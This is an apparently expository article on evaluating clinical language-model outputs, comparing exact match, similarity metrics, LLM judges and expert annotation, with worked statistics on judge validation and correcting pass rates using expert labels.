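A correlation shows how much two methods disagree, but not why. Comparing an output's exact-match result, similarity score and expert verdict often suggests the reason.

| Exact match | Similarity | Expert | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | High | Accepts | A correct answer in other words | Improve the normalisation rules |
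| Fail | High | Rejects | A small change with a large clinical effect, or an omission | Check negations, numbers, sides and drug names |
| Fail | Low | Accepts | Another valid answer, a different style or an incomplete reference | Add references, or use a rubric |
| Pass | High | Rejects | A wrong reference, or a fault that the reference doesn't cover | Correct the reference, or score that quality separately |

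Exact match may also fail an output that an expert accepts because the answer is in the wrong format. Phi-4-reasoning-plus scored 0% on ClinIQLink's true/false questions because it surrounded its answers with long reasoning, and the scoring program could not extract any of the 813 answers. A clinician reading the full responses might have found many correct answers. This kind of failure matters much more if another program will use the output than if a person will read it.

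Exact match and expert annotation can disagree and both be right, because exact match checks the final answer while the experts score the reasoning. In one MedThink-Bench question, a patient develops pneumonia a week after entering hospital. Llama 3.3 70B named the wrong bacterium, so it failed on exact match, but its explanation contained two of the three necessary steps. The two measures also favour different models overall. OpenAI's o3 had the highest accuracy on final answers, 69%, while MedGemma-27B had the highest expert score for reasoning but an accuracy of only 38%. A program extracted the final answers from the responses, so extraction errors may have contributed to this gap. The final answer matters more for a tool that suggests a diagnosis, but a teaching tool also needs sound reasoning.

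Outputs that score high on similarity but that an expert would reject are the most dangerous, because an evaluator who relies on similarity will never look at them. In the hospitalization study, a relative asked whether an 88-year-old woman who had hit her head had really needed antibiotics. The note recorded that she was developing pneumonia, but one system answered that doctors had given the antibiotics as a precaution against infection after the head injury. The answer reads well and has the right patient, drug and injury, but it gives the wrong reason, and it received the worst rating for use of evidence. The rewritten X-ray reports that Li and colleagues tested contain many errors of this kind.

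When the exact match and semantic similarity scores are both low but the expert accepts the output, the reference is usually too narrow for the task. One such case means little, but if most of these cases come from the same model, the metric is probably penalising that model's style. Counting each combination of scores and expert judgement separately for each model helps to detect this.

### Which results can be compared across studies

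BERTScore's 0.41 on rare-disease answers is a Spearman correlation for single answers, while its 0.56 on hospitalization questions is a Kendall correlation for systems, so the higher number doesn't show that BERTScore works better for hospitalization. Kendall correlations are usually lower than Spearman correlations on the same data, and a Spearman correlation of 0.41 corresponds to a Kendall correlation of about 0.28. *Direct-Scoring NLG Evaluators Can Use Pairwise Comparisons Too* (2025) defines a third level, which correlates different systems' scores on each document and then averages the correlations over documents. This removes the effect of differences in difficulty between documents, which can raise or lower a correlation that pools all the outputs.

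The correlation also depends strongly on how much quality varies within the sample. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) compared metrics with expert ratings of translations of Galen, the ancient Greek physician. BERTScore's correlation with those ratings was −0.10 on one text and 0.85 on another, where a few very bad translations were easy to tell from the good ones. Sharma and colleagues instead asked experts to review 175 CT reports on which the metrics conflicted most. This is an efficient way to learn from disagreement, but correlations from such a sample don't describe ordinary reports.

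The studies also differ in their raters. The rare-disease study averaged three specialists' ratings, which tends to give higher correlations than using one physician's ratings. Some qualities are also harder to judge than others, and Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* that chance-corrected agreement is therefore not comparable between criteria.

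Comparing metrics within one study is safer than comparing them across studies, because the outputs and raters are the same. In the rare-disease study, the approximate 95% confidence intervals are 0.08 to 0.39 for METEOR, 0.26 to 0.54 for BERTScore and 0.68 to 0.82 for GPT-4 as a judge. The true intervals are probably somewhat wider, because the 150 answers cover only 25 questions. It is unclear from these data whether BERTScore is better than METEOR, but GPT-4's lead over both is too large to be explained by the small sample.

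## Using language models as judges

In the rare-disease study, a GPT-4 judge agreed with physicians more closely than any similarity score did. An LLM judge's prompt usually contains the output to be judged, the criteria, a scale and the required answer format. It may also include the patient's notes, a reference answer or scored examples. The judge returns a score or label, often with a short reason.

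A language model judge shares features with both semantic similarity and expert annotation. It can run on every output at little cost, like a similarity score, but it can also apply a rubric without a reference answer, as a clinician would. Unlike a similarity score, it may score the same text differently on a second run.

A language model judge can give convincing reasons for a score that is far off. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a summary that physicians gave a median score of 2 out of 5 for synthesis. GPT-4o gave it 5, citing its "excellent synthesis". GPT-o3-mini, a model that reasons at length before answering, gave it 2 because the summary listed loosely grouped facts without setting priorities.

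*Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), a review of LLM judges, describes a common refinement called G-Eval. The judge first writes out steps for applying each criterion. The final score is an average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. If it assigns 0.6 to a score of 4 and 0.4 to a score of 3, the result is 3.6. This weighting helps separate outputs that would otherwise tie.

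### Scales, pairs and pass-or-fail checks

| Format | Example of a question | What a bad judge causes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating on a scale | How succinct is this summary, from 1 to 5? | A hospital overestimates or underestimates a model |
| Choosing between two outputs | Which discharge summary is better organised? | The wrong model wins |
| Pass or fail | Does this section contain an error? | Harmful text gets through, or false alarms waste clinicians' time |

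Language model judges most commonly rate outputs on a scale. Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, found this format in 42 of 49 studies. It requires only one judgement per output for each criterion, but the judge has to be able to distinguish a 3 from a 4.

Choosing between two outputs avoids that problem, but the winner may still be unsafe. It also takes more judgements. Ten models require 45 comparisons per case, or 90 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Showing both orders is worthwhile because judges often favour an output for its position.

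Pass-or-fail checks are closest to a safety check, so evaluators should report missed errors and false alarms separately.

### Checking a text fact by fact

A judge that reads a whole summary at once can overlook a single false statement. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, instead check each statement against the patient's record in three steps:

1. **Split the text.** A program divides the summary into sentences, or a language model rewrites it as short claims that each state one thing. The patient's notes go through the same process.
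2. **Find evidence.** For each statement, a search by embeddings and shared words retrieves up to 50 related facts from the notes.
3. **Decide support.** A judge labels the statement "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed" and gives a reason.

In one example, a summary gave worsening septic shock as the reason doctors had intubated a patient. According to the retrieved notes, they had intubated the patient for a procedure, so the judge answered "not supported". A similarity score probably wouldn't have revealed this error, since the patient did have septic shock and was intubated.

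Chung and colleagues tested VeriFact on hospital-course summaries for 100 patients in MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. Each patient had one summary by a clinician and one by Llama 3.1 70B. Three clinicians labelled each of the 13,290 statements from these summaries, which took 1,618 hours in total. The table shows the results for the model-written summaries.

| Unit | Agreement between clinicians | VeriFact's agreement with the clinicians' final label |
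|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% |
| Single claims | 88.5% | 88.8% |

The paper's headline compares 92.7% with 88.5%, but the first figure is for sentences and the second is for claims. The comparison also has the same flaw as the one for MedHELM's jury, because the final label is mostly a majority vote. If the clinicians nearly always split two to one when they disagreed, each matched the majority on about 92% of sentences and 94% of claims. Those figures are too high to be a fair benchmark, because each clinician's own vote counts towards the majority. A fair benchmark is therefore between 85% and 92% for sentences and between 88% and 94% for claims. VeriFact is at the top of the range for sentences and at the bottom of the range for claims.

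Clinicians agreed poorly on unsupported statements, which matter most. When at least one clinician chose "not supported", pairs of clinicians agreed only 31% to 34% of the time. If one of three clinicians disagrees with the other two, one pair in three agrees (33%), so the typical case was probably one clinician who saw a problem and two who didn't. A majority vote would discard that clinician's objection even if it was correct.

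Splitting the text can also introduce errors. When one summary listed several tests and then several conditions they had ruled out, the model produced the claim that an ultrasound of the heart had shown no infection around the eyes. Keeping sentences whole avoids such mistakes, but 19.8% of the sentences in clinicians' own summaries were fragments, instructions or questions that nobody could label as true or false.

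VeriFact can't detect omissions, because it only checks what the text contains. It also treats the record as true, so a mistake copied from an old note counts as support. The same Llama model wrote the summaries, split them and judged them, so it may have missed the kinds of error it tends to make.

### Which facts could the model have known?

*Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (November 2026) introduces FairSumEval, which checks each fact in both the model's summary and the physician's. A judge, GPT-OSS 120B, decides whether the notes that the model received support the fact and whether the other summary contains it. The judge must quote the exact words that support a fact, so a person can check each positive answer quickly.

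The study covers 200 admissions from MIMIC-III. The table shows the results for summaries by Llama 3.3 70B.

| | Supported by the notes | No support found |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians' facts that the model also stated | 2,091 of 6,301 | 516 of 27,221 |
| Model's facts that the physicians also stated | 3,240 of 6,814 | 946 of 3,603 |

Only 18.8% of the physicians' facts had support in the notes. The model's recall is therefore 8% against the whole reference but 33% against the facts it could have found. The 33% figure is the better measure of how much the model missed, because the 8% figure also counts facts that the notes did not support.

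The method also gives each column an overlap score, a Jaccard index that uses the average of the two match counts. This score averaged 0.255 for supported facts and 0.030 for the rest. The two scores had a correlation of only 0.22 across admissions, so a single combined score would hide which kind of agreement a model had achieved.

The 18.8% figure probably reflects the database as much as the physicians. Chung and colleagues point out that MIMIC-III lacks the ordinary-ward notes that the physicians could read. The model also received no structured laboratory results or medication orders. For 86 admissions, the notes were too long for the model and lost their latest pages, but the figure was even lower, at 14.3%, when all the notes fitted.

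Five clinicians checked 20 of the judge's decisions on each question and agreed with 19, which is encouraging, but the sample is tiny. Claude Opus 4.6 checked 797 decisions on support and disagreed with 10% of the "supported" labels and 14% of the others. If those rates apply to the physicians' facts, Claude would have found support for about 28% of them. Most would still lack support, but the exact share depends on the judge.

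### Where judges agree with clinicians

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (May 2026) gives the broadest favourable evidence. Ten of the 134 studies it covers reported a Cohen's kappa between judge and experts, ranging from 0.59 to 0.88 with a median of 0.78. Another 13 results were correlations, ranging from 0.40 to 0.94 with a median of 0.69. These are good figures, but they come from a small share of the studies, and teams may be more likely to report agreement when it is high.

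The same review shows that such figures can depend heavily on how agreement is defined. One judge's agreement was 83% when it had to match at least one expert, but 51% when it had to match the majority. In another study, Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 on ordinary medical concepts but 0.24 on concepts the researchers had deliberately altered. The result on altered concepts is more relevant because an evaluator needs a judge mainly to notice errors.

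Li and colleagues found that agreement was highest for structured documentation, at 0.82 to 0.93, and lowest for complex reasoning, at 0.47 to 0.71. These ranges mix different statistics, so they are only a rough guide. Thirteen of the 49 studies had no human validators, and the rest had a median of three. In 36 studies, nobody tested the judge for bias.

Two validation studies show what good results look like. Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, tested a judge on a Mayo Clinic chatbot that answers questions from patients having surgery. Two physicians classified each of 1,285 real exchanges with 112 patients and settled disagreements by discussion. The judge followed the same decision tree as the physicians. It first determined whether the question was within the chatbot's scope, then whether the chatbot had handled it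 properly, and finally assigned one of four labels.

The team refined the prompt on 132 simulated questions and then froze it. On the real exchanges, the judge's label matched the physicians' label 93.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.85. The table combines the four labels into two.

| | Physicians: correct | Physicians: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 878 | 35 |
| Judge: incorrect | 50 | 322 |

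If physicians had read only the 372 responses that the judge rejected, they would have read 29% of the total and found 90% of the incorrect ones. This would have greatly reduced their reading, but they would have missed 35 patients' exchanges with a wrong or unsuitable response. In half of the 50 false alarms, the judge rejected the response for not being complete or specific enough, which is a fairly harmless kind of strictness.

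The judge and the chatbot both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they may have been prone to some of the same errors. The study covers one chatbot in one health system. Its confidence intervals treat exchanges with the same patient as independent, so they are probably too narrow.

Croxford and colleagues built a judge for PDSQI-9, the instrument for rating summaries of several clinical notes. They used 160 summaries for development and 40 for testing. GPT-o3-mini, with five scored examples in its prompt, reached an ICC of 0.82 with the physicians' ratings. Each rating took the model 22 seconds, compared with about ten minutes for a physician, and cost about five cents.

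That ICC compares the median score from up to seven physicians with the median from seven runs of the judge, and it gives the reliability of the average of these two medians. The equivalent for a single median is about 0.69, close to the study's Krippendorff's alpha of 0.68. The ICC is also the consistency version, which ignores any constant difference between the judge's and physicians' scores. The judge usually matched the physicians' score or exceeded it by one point, which suggests that it was too generous.

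The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) between the judge's and the physicians' scores had a confidence interval of 0.77 to 0.85. This is too narrow for 40 summaries, so the calculation probably pools the scores for different attributes. Some of the agreement may then arise because the judge and the physicians both scored some attributes higher than others. On a separate task, listing patients' problems from progress notes, the ICC was 0.71.

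### The Essen audit

Pakull and colleagues published a much less favourable result in November 2026. They asked what would change if a language model replaced the expert panel. They tested six open-weight models, with 24 to 235 billion parameters, on German texts from University Hospital Essen. A hospital can run these models on its own computers.

| Texts | Format | Size | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
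| Summaries of radiology, pathology and surgery reports | Scale, 7 criteria | 105 summaries | 3 or 4 clinicians per summary |
| Summaries of nursing records | Scale for 8 criteria, yes/no for 2 | 97 summaries | At least 4 raters per summary |
| Discharge summaries, one by a person and one by a model | Pairs, 5 criteria | 35 pairs | 4 clinicians |
| Letters explaining cancer recommendations to patients | Pass or fail | 710 sections | 2 oncologists |

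Each judge received three kinds of prompt. The first contained the rubric as the raters saw it, the second added detailed rules from the raters' codebook, and the third added examples of judgements. In a fourth set-up, three of the models voted.

For each format, the team chose a judge that agreed well with the experts and counted the decisions it would have changed. GPT-OSS 120B with examples judged the scales and pairs, and Qwen3 235B with rules checked for errors.

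| Effect of replacing the experts | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings that moved to another category | 57.2% | 48.5% to 64.8% |
| Pairs with a different winner | 41.7% | 26.9% to 58.4% |
| Major or critical errors missed | 10% | 5% to 18% |

Many of the judge's errors were systematic. On the report summaries, it scored succinctness 1.31 points too high on average and accuracy 0.66 points too high. It scored the thoroughness of nursing summaries 1.05 points too low. A hospital that relied on this judge would therefore overestimate the accuracy of its report summaries.

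The figure of 57.2% sounds worse than it is, because a single expert would also have changed many categories. The audit doesn't give the equivalent figure for a single expert, but its human benchmark was an average error of 0.53 points on the report summaries and 0.82 on the nursing summaries. The judge's consistently generous scoring is a bigger concern, because averaging doesn't remove it.

The experts and the judge each compared 35 pairs of summaries, one human-written and one model-written, on five criteria, giving 175 verdicts each. The experts preferred the human-written summary in 148 verdicts, the model's in 13 and neither in 14. The judge preferred the human-written summary in 116 and the model's in 59, and never declared a tie. It disagreed with the experts on 73 verdicts, including all 14 of their ties. Always choosing the human-written summary would have produced only 27 disagreements.

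Pakull and colleagues conclude that all six judges favoured model-written text. The judge in this test clearly favoured it more than the experts did, although random errors would also have moved its verdicts towards an even split. The team's other evidence is weaker. When the human-written summary moved from first to second place, most of the votes that changed went to the model's summary, which then came first. A judge that preferred whichever text came first would change its votes in the same way.

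Swapping the order of the two summaries reversed between 17% and 34% of votes, depending on the judge. MedGemma, a model with medical training, agreed with the experts 54% of the time when the human-written summary came first and 30% when it came second.

Judges caught between 13% (MedGemma) and 90% (Qwen3 235B) of serious errors, both with rules in the prompt. Qwen3 also raised many false alarms. The published figures imply, very roughly, that it flagged two fifths of all sections, although only about one in nine sections contained a serious error. The version of Qwen3 that reasons before answering raised fewer false alarms but caught only 62% of the serious errors.

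On the rating scales, the judges' scores diverged most from the experts' where the experts were unanimous. Pakull and colleagues consider this dangerous because clinicians are most likely to trust a judge on clear cases. However, their measure of divergence is stricter on such cases. If every expert gives a 4, a judge's score of 5 matches none of them, but if the experts are split between 3, 4 and 5, it matches some. The judges' average error was slightly smaller on the unanimous cases. In the paired comparisons, the divergence was greatest where the experts were split.

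The audit has important limits. It covered only 35 pairs, and all the texts and experts came from one hospital. Each set of texts appeared in only one format, so an apparent difference between formats may be due to the texts themselves. The six models date from 2025. Newer models or the best closed ones may do better, but another audit would be needed to establish that.

### Rules and examples in the prompt

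In the Essen audit, giving the six judge models detailed rules for interpreting the rubric increased every model's average error on the rating scales, by up to 0.25 points. Examples reduced this error for three models, by up to 0.08 points, and slightly increased it for another. Examples also improved all six models' accuracy on pairs, by up to 14 percentage points.

Rules in the prompt helped four models catch more errors but made MedGemma catch fewer. Examples raised one model's catch rate by 17 percentage points and lowered another's by 15. No prompt improved any model's results on all three formats, and the vote among three models brought no clear gain.

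Pakull and colleagues suggest that rules override a model's existing understanding of words such as "accurate", while examples refine it. Alternatively, the examples may show how the raters actually made their judgments, which could differ from what the codebook told them to do. The audit can't distinguish between these explanations.

Detailed guidance has worked well elsewhere. Genovese and colleagues describe a study of 94 medical answers in which GPT-4o's average error, on a scale from 0 to 3, fell from 1.20 with a basic prompt to 0.94 with examples and 0.62 with scoring guidelines. The study compared GPT-4o with a single reviewer, and the researchers revised the prompt repeatedly, so some of the gain may not carry over to new cases. A team should test both basic and detailed prompts on its own outputs.

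### How both sets of results can be true

Agreement can be high even when many ratings change. In the Essen audit, the judges' AC2 on the report summaries was between 0.62 and 0.87, which most readers would consider good. With quadratic weights on a five-point scale, a one-point error gets 94% of the credit, so a judge that rated every summary one point too high would change every rating and still have a weighted agreement of 94%. The same constant shift would not affect the PDSQI-9 judge's ICC.

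The tasks also differed. The Mayo Clinic judge had a decision tree, approved medical guidance and a prompt that the team had tuned for one chatbot. More than a quarter of the responses were incorrect, so there were plenty of errors to find. The Essen judges had to make fine distinctions, such as whether a summary deserved a 3 or a 4 for usefulness. Genovese and colleagues report a similar contrast in another study, in which judges matched experts on 99% of ratings for grammar but only 68% for missing content and 49% for empathy. Agreement on grammar may have been easy because nearly all the answers were grammatical.

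The favourable and unfavourable studies found similar rates of missed errors. The Mayo Clinic judge passed 9.8% of incorrect responses, and the best Essen judge missed 10% of serious errors. The studies differed mainly in false alarms, which affected 5% of correct responses at the Mayo Clinic and, by the rough estimate above, about a third of the sections without serious errors in Essen. Whether missing one error in ten is acceptable depends on what happens to the outputs that the judge passes.

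It is unclear how much of the remaining difference comes from the language, the models or the texts, because no study varied these separately.

### What to test before relying on a judge

A published agreement figure applies to one combination of judge, prompt, task and language. Before relying on a judge, a team should test its own combination on outputs it did not use to write the prompt.

| Possible fault | Test |
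|---|---|
| Misses serious errors | Count how many errors found by clinicians it catches, and plant others that are rare |
| Raises too many false alarms | Count how many acceptable outputs it rejects |
| Too generous or too strict | Calculate the average difference from the experts, with its sign, for each criterion |
| Prefers a position | Show each pair in both orders, and count a reversed verdict as a tie |
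| Prefers long or polished text | Add harmless padding to some outputs and see whether their scores rise |
| Shares the model's blind spots | Compare it with a judge from another model family on outputs that clinicians have checked |
| Gives unstable verdicts | Run it several times on the same outputs |

How precisely a test measures a judge's miss rate depends more on the number of errors in the test than on the number of outputs. If a judge catches all of 20 errors, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%. Showing with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5% would take about 60 errors, all of them caught. If serious errors occur in one output in 50, clinicians would need to read about 3,000 outputs to find 60, so planting errors is often the only practical option. Planted errors may be easier to notice than real ones, so the team should report the two catch rates separately.

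The comparison with experts also needs a human baseline, so at least two clinicians should rate the same outputs independently. The team should repeat the tests whenever the judge's model or prompt changes, because even a small change can alter the results.

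## Combining the methods in one evaluation

Anyone who combines automatic scores with expert annotation must decide which outputs the clinicians will read and how their verdicts will change the final result. Both choices depend on the purpose of the evaluation.

### A protocol in six steps

1. Write down the decision that the evaluation serves, who will make it, and which results would lead to a "no".
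2. Give each field of the output one primary score that suits its form and clinical use.
3. Run exact match on every field with a fixed form.
4. Use a similarity score or an LLM judge to sort the outputs that exact match failed or could not score.
5. Send clinicians a random sample of all outputs, plus the outputs on which the automatic methods disagree and those where an error could do the most harm.
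6. Apply a separate limit to serious errors, which no other score can offset.

McKinney and colleagues advise setting objectives and endpoints in a protocol before the study starts. A hospital that sets its pass mark after seeing the results can always choose one that its preferred system meets.

Exact match comes first because it takes almost no time or money and can score most of the fixed fields. It relies on the reference answers, so the team should audit those before scoring. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), an LLM agent checked each of the 1,047 test labels in MedCalc-Bench five times and flagged suspect labels by a vote among the five runs. A physician then spot-checked seven of the flagged labels, which is too few to measure how reliable the flags were. A hospital could still use the same procedure to decide which references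 a clinician should reread first.

The random sample in step 5 shows how common errors are, but it is easy to skip because the targeted outputs contain more of them. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* describes judges as co-pilots that handle routine items and pass uncertain or high-stakes cases to experts. This uses experts' time well, but only a random sample lets them see some of the judge's confident mistakes on cases that seem routine.

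Clinicians should label outputs without seeing the automatic verdict. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of product and film recommendations, the labelling form showed the automatic judge's verdict. The paper acknowledges that this biases the human labels towards the judge's.

### A discharge-letter system

Suppose a hospital has a system that drafts discharge letters. Each draft has a medication list in fixed fields, a free-text summary of the stay, and advice on follow-up. The hospital must decide whether to use these drafts, with a ward doctor checking and signing each one.

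The hospital sets two requirements for each part of the letter. First, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the share of acceptable drafts must be at least 85% for medication lists, 75% for summaries and 80% for advice. A draft is acceptable if it needs minor edits at most. Second, the hospital must be 95% confident that no more than 3% of drafts contain serious errors, meaning errors that could injure a patient if the doctor missed them. With 100 letters, only a count of zero meets this limit, because even zero would occur about one time in twenty if the true rate were 3%.

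The team uses 200 older letters to write its scoring rules and judge prompts, freezes them, and runs the system on 1,000 consecutive new discharges. A medication list passes exact match only if every entry has the right drug, dose and frequency. Of the 1,000 lists, 850 pass. A judge compares the other 150 with their references and labels 108 equivalent and 42 different. It also compares the 850 passing lists with the patients' notes and finds 20 that seem to contradict them, which could mean the reference is wrong. Clinicians read the 42 lists labeled different and the 20 that seem to contradict the notes, plus 18 that the judge called equivalent but that include a blood thinner, insulin or an opioid.

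For the summaries, the primary score is a judge's fact-by-fact check, which will be tested against the clinicians' labels. The advice has no single right answer, so its primary score is the clinicians' rating. A judge only suggests extra letters for them to read. Two clinicians independently read 100 randomly chosen letters in full, and a third settles their disagreements.

| Part of the letter | Automatic score, 1,000 letters | Experts accept, random 100 (95% interval) | Serious errors, random 100 (upper limit) | Serious errors in targeted reading | Result |
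|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medication list | 85% pass exact match | 95 (89% to 98%) | 0 (3%) | 4 | Meets both requirements |
| Summary | 91% pass the fact check | 88 (80% to 93%) | 0 (3%) | 1 | Meets both requirements |
| Follow-up advice | 97% pass the judge | 90 (83% to 94%) | 3 (8%) | 5 | Fails the limit on serious errors |

The judge rated the advice most favourably, although it was the only part that failed. Suppose that all three serious errors in the random sample were omissions, such as leaving out a repeat scan requested in the notes. A judge that mainly checks for false statements would miss them. The hospital could use the system for the first two parts and have doctors write the advice themselves.

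The four serious medication errors from the targeted reading don't count towards the rate in the random sample, because the team chose those lists for being suspicious or risky. They do show that at least 4 of the 1,000 lists had a serious error. If all four involved a drug that a doctor had changed on the day of discharge, the team has found a fault it can fix.

A 3% limit is easier to defend if the hospital knows how often its doctors' own letters contain serious errors. To find out, it could add some of those letters to the set the clinicians review, without telling them which are which.

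### When a single number is defensible

The experts' three acceptance rates average 91%. A rival system with 86% for medication lists, 96% for summaries and 94% for advice would average 92% and rank first, even though it would get nearly three times as many medication lists wrong. Neither average reflects the serious errors. McKinney and colleagues raise the same concern about large benchmarks, whose aggregate scores can hide differences between tasks.

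Averaging different kinds of score creates another problem, because the score with the widest spread has the most influence on the result. In the ClinIQLink challenge, the similarity scores barely separated the two Llama models, so an equal-weight average of the four scores would mostly reflect the multiple-choice results, even though nobody had decided that these mattered most.

Opposite errors can also cancel out within a single rate. The judge in the recommendation study made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, but these 24 errors shifted the overall rate by only 0.04.

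A composite score is defensible when its parts share a unit that matters to the people making the decision, such as the minutes a doctor needs to correct the letter. A wrong dose and a clumsy sentence both take time to fix, so adding those times gives a meaningful total. Correction time doesn't capture errors the doctor overlooks, so the limit on serious errors has to remain separate from the composite. If the parts need weights, the team should fix them in advance, as with the Tversky index, publish the parts next to the total, and check whether other reasonable weights would change the ranking.

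### Correcting exact match with 100 expert labels

Exact match passed 85% of the medication lists, but the experts accepted 95 of the 100 they read. The earlier 100-output table shows their labels. Exact match passed 85 of the 95 accepted lists, a sensitivity of 85/95 = 0.895, and failed three of the five rejected lists, a specificity of 3/5 = 0.60.

The Rogan–Gladen correction uses these two rates to adjust the pass rate. It comes from epidemiology, where researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges, but it works for any pass-or-fail score:

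corrected rate = (pass rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here it gives (0.85 + 0.60 − 1) ÷ (0.895 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.45 ÷ 0.495 = 91%.

The result depends heavily on how many of the five bad lists exact match caught. If it had caught four, the corrected rate would be 94%. With two, the rate would be 85%, and with one, 53%. In the recommendation study, one catalogue had only three labels for estimating specificity, and three of its four corrected rates fell below zero.

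The difference estimator is simpler. In the sample, the experts accepted 95% of answers and exact match passed 87%, so exact match was 8 points too low. Adding 8 points to its 85% pass rate on the full set gives an estimate of 93%. This is the basic estimator in prediction-powered inference (PPI), a family of methods that combine many automated predictions with a few trusted labels.

A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the automatic score counts. Exact match passed 87% of the sample but 85% of the full set, so the sample may be slightly better than the rest. Each method's estimate is the experts' 95% minus a multiple of that 2-point gap, by a relationship that Fiedler (2026) derives in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. The multiple is 1 for the difference estimator and 1 ÷ *J* for Rogan–Gladen, or about 2 here, where *J* is Youden's J (sensitivity + specificity −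 1). PPI++ picks the multiple that makes the estimate least variable, about 0.2 here.

| Method | Estimated share acceptable | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match alone | 85% | 83% to 87% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 91% | 75% to 100% |
| Difference estimator | 93% | 86% to 100% |
| PPI++ | 95% | 88% to 98% |
| The 100 expert labels alone | 95% | 89% to 98% |

Exact match alone has the narrowest interval, but that interval excludes all the other estimates. The interval accounts for chance in which letters were chosen but not for the scorer's errors.

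The expert labels alone give a more precise estimate than either Rogan–Gladen or the difference estimator, and PPI++ barely improves on it. Lee and colleagues give a condition under which Rogan–Gladen beats expert labels alone, assuming unlimited automatic scores. If 95% of outputs are acceptable, the scorer must correctly classify about 96% of the acceptable outputs and about 96% of the unacceptable ones. Even if half are unacceptable, it must correctly classify about 85% of each. None of the seven LLM judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, met the condition.

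Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that the difference estimator has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and that PPI++ does at least as well as either. On Chatbot Arena data with about 40 to 50 human labels per comparison, the 90% intervals were on average 27 to 30 points wide for PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide for Rogan–Gladen. An interval 90 points wide gives almost no information about which model people prefer.

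How much the automatic scores help depends on how well they predict the experts' labels. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, gives a formula for this. If *N* outputs have automatic scores, *n* of them also have expert labels, and *R*² is the squared correlation between the two, the combination is worth about

*N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − *n*)/*n* × (1 − *R*²))

expert labels. In the example, *R*² is only 0.10, so 1,000 exact-match scores make the 100 labels worth about 110. With an *R*² of 0.70, the same 100 labels would be worth 270. Kim objects to the common practice of using expert ratings to approve a judge and then reporting only the judge's scores. The formula supports this, because the ratings remain useful after the judge has been approved.

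### What the corrections assume

All these methods treat the expert labels as the truth, so if the clinicians are too lenient, the corrected rate will be too high. They also assume that the outputs are independent. If several outputs come from the same patient, the bootstrap can resample patients rather than individual outputs. It also has to reflect the uncertainty in the scorer's error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, does this by redrawing the classifier's sensitivity and specificity each time it resamples the papers.

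When the expert labels come from another set of outputs, such as last year's letters, the two methods rely on different assumptions. The difference estimator assumes that the average gap between the automatic and expert scores stays the same, but the gap usually changes if the share of good outputs changes. Rogan–Gladen assumes only that the scorer's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) confirms this advantage in a test against its own method. When the share of good outputs differed between the labelled set and the test set, Rogan–Gladen's average bias stayed below 0.007, while the paper's method was off by up to 0.14.

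However, a scorer's error rates may also differ between models. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions, using Mistral Large as the judge. The judge's *J* was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, barely better than guessing. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen. Rogan–Gladen with one set of error rates for both models estimated that Gemma was 33 points less accurate (interval 19 to 49). PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 15 points.

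Anyone comparing two systems should therefore collect expert labels for each. This also applies to exact match, because its error rates depend on how a system words its answers. If *J* is close to zero for either system, Fiedler advises weakening the conclusion rather than looking for a better correction.

### Reading more of the likely failures

The random 100 contained only five bad medication lists, which is why the estimate of specificity was so poor. The team can find more by oversampling the lists that failed exact match. Suppose clinicians read 50 random lists from the 850 passes and 50 from the 150 fails, and accept 49 of the passes and 38 of the fails. They have now seen 13 bad lists. The plain acceptance rate is 87%, which is too low because a third of the fails are in the sample but only about 6% of the passes. Weighting each group by its share of all the lists corrects this:

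0.85 × 49/50 + 0.15 × 38/50 = 94.7%

This estimate is about as precise as one from 137 random labels. The best split samples each group in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its labels. Here that means about 65 passes and 35 fails, which would match the precision of about 150 random labels.

Reading too few passes is risky. The single bad pass represents 17 lists in the full set, but the true number of bad passes could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 90. If the clinicians had read only ten passes and found no errors, up to a quarter of all passes could still be bad.

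*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of sampling on general benchmarks. A smaller model answered each question ten times, and the questions were grouped by how much its answers varied. Groups with more variation were given proportionally more labels. This reduced the squared error by up to 28% compared with random sampling, and needed 23% fewer labels on average. A few broad groups are safer than giving every question its own sampling probability and weight, which did no better than random sampling. With individual weights, a question that the small model is confident about but the large model gets wrong is unlikely to be sampled, and gets a very large weight if it is. The benchmark questions had answers that a program could check, so the reductions may be different for clinical free text.

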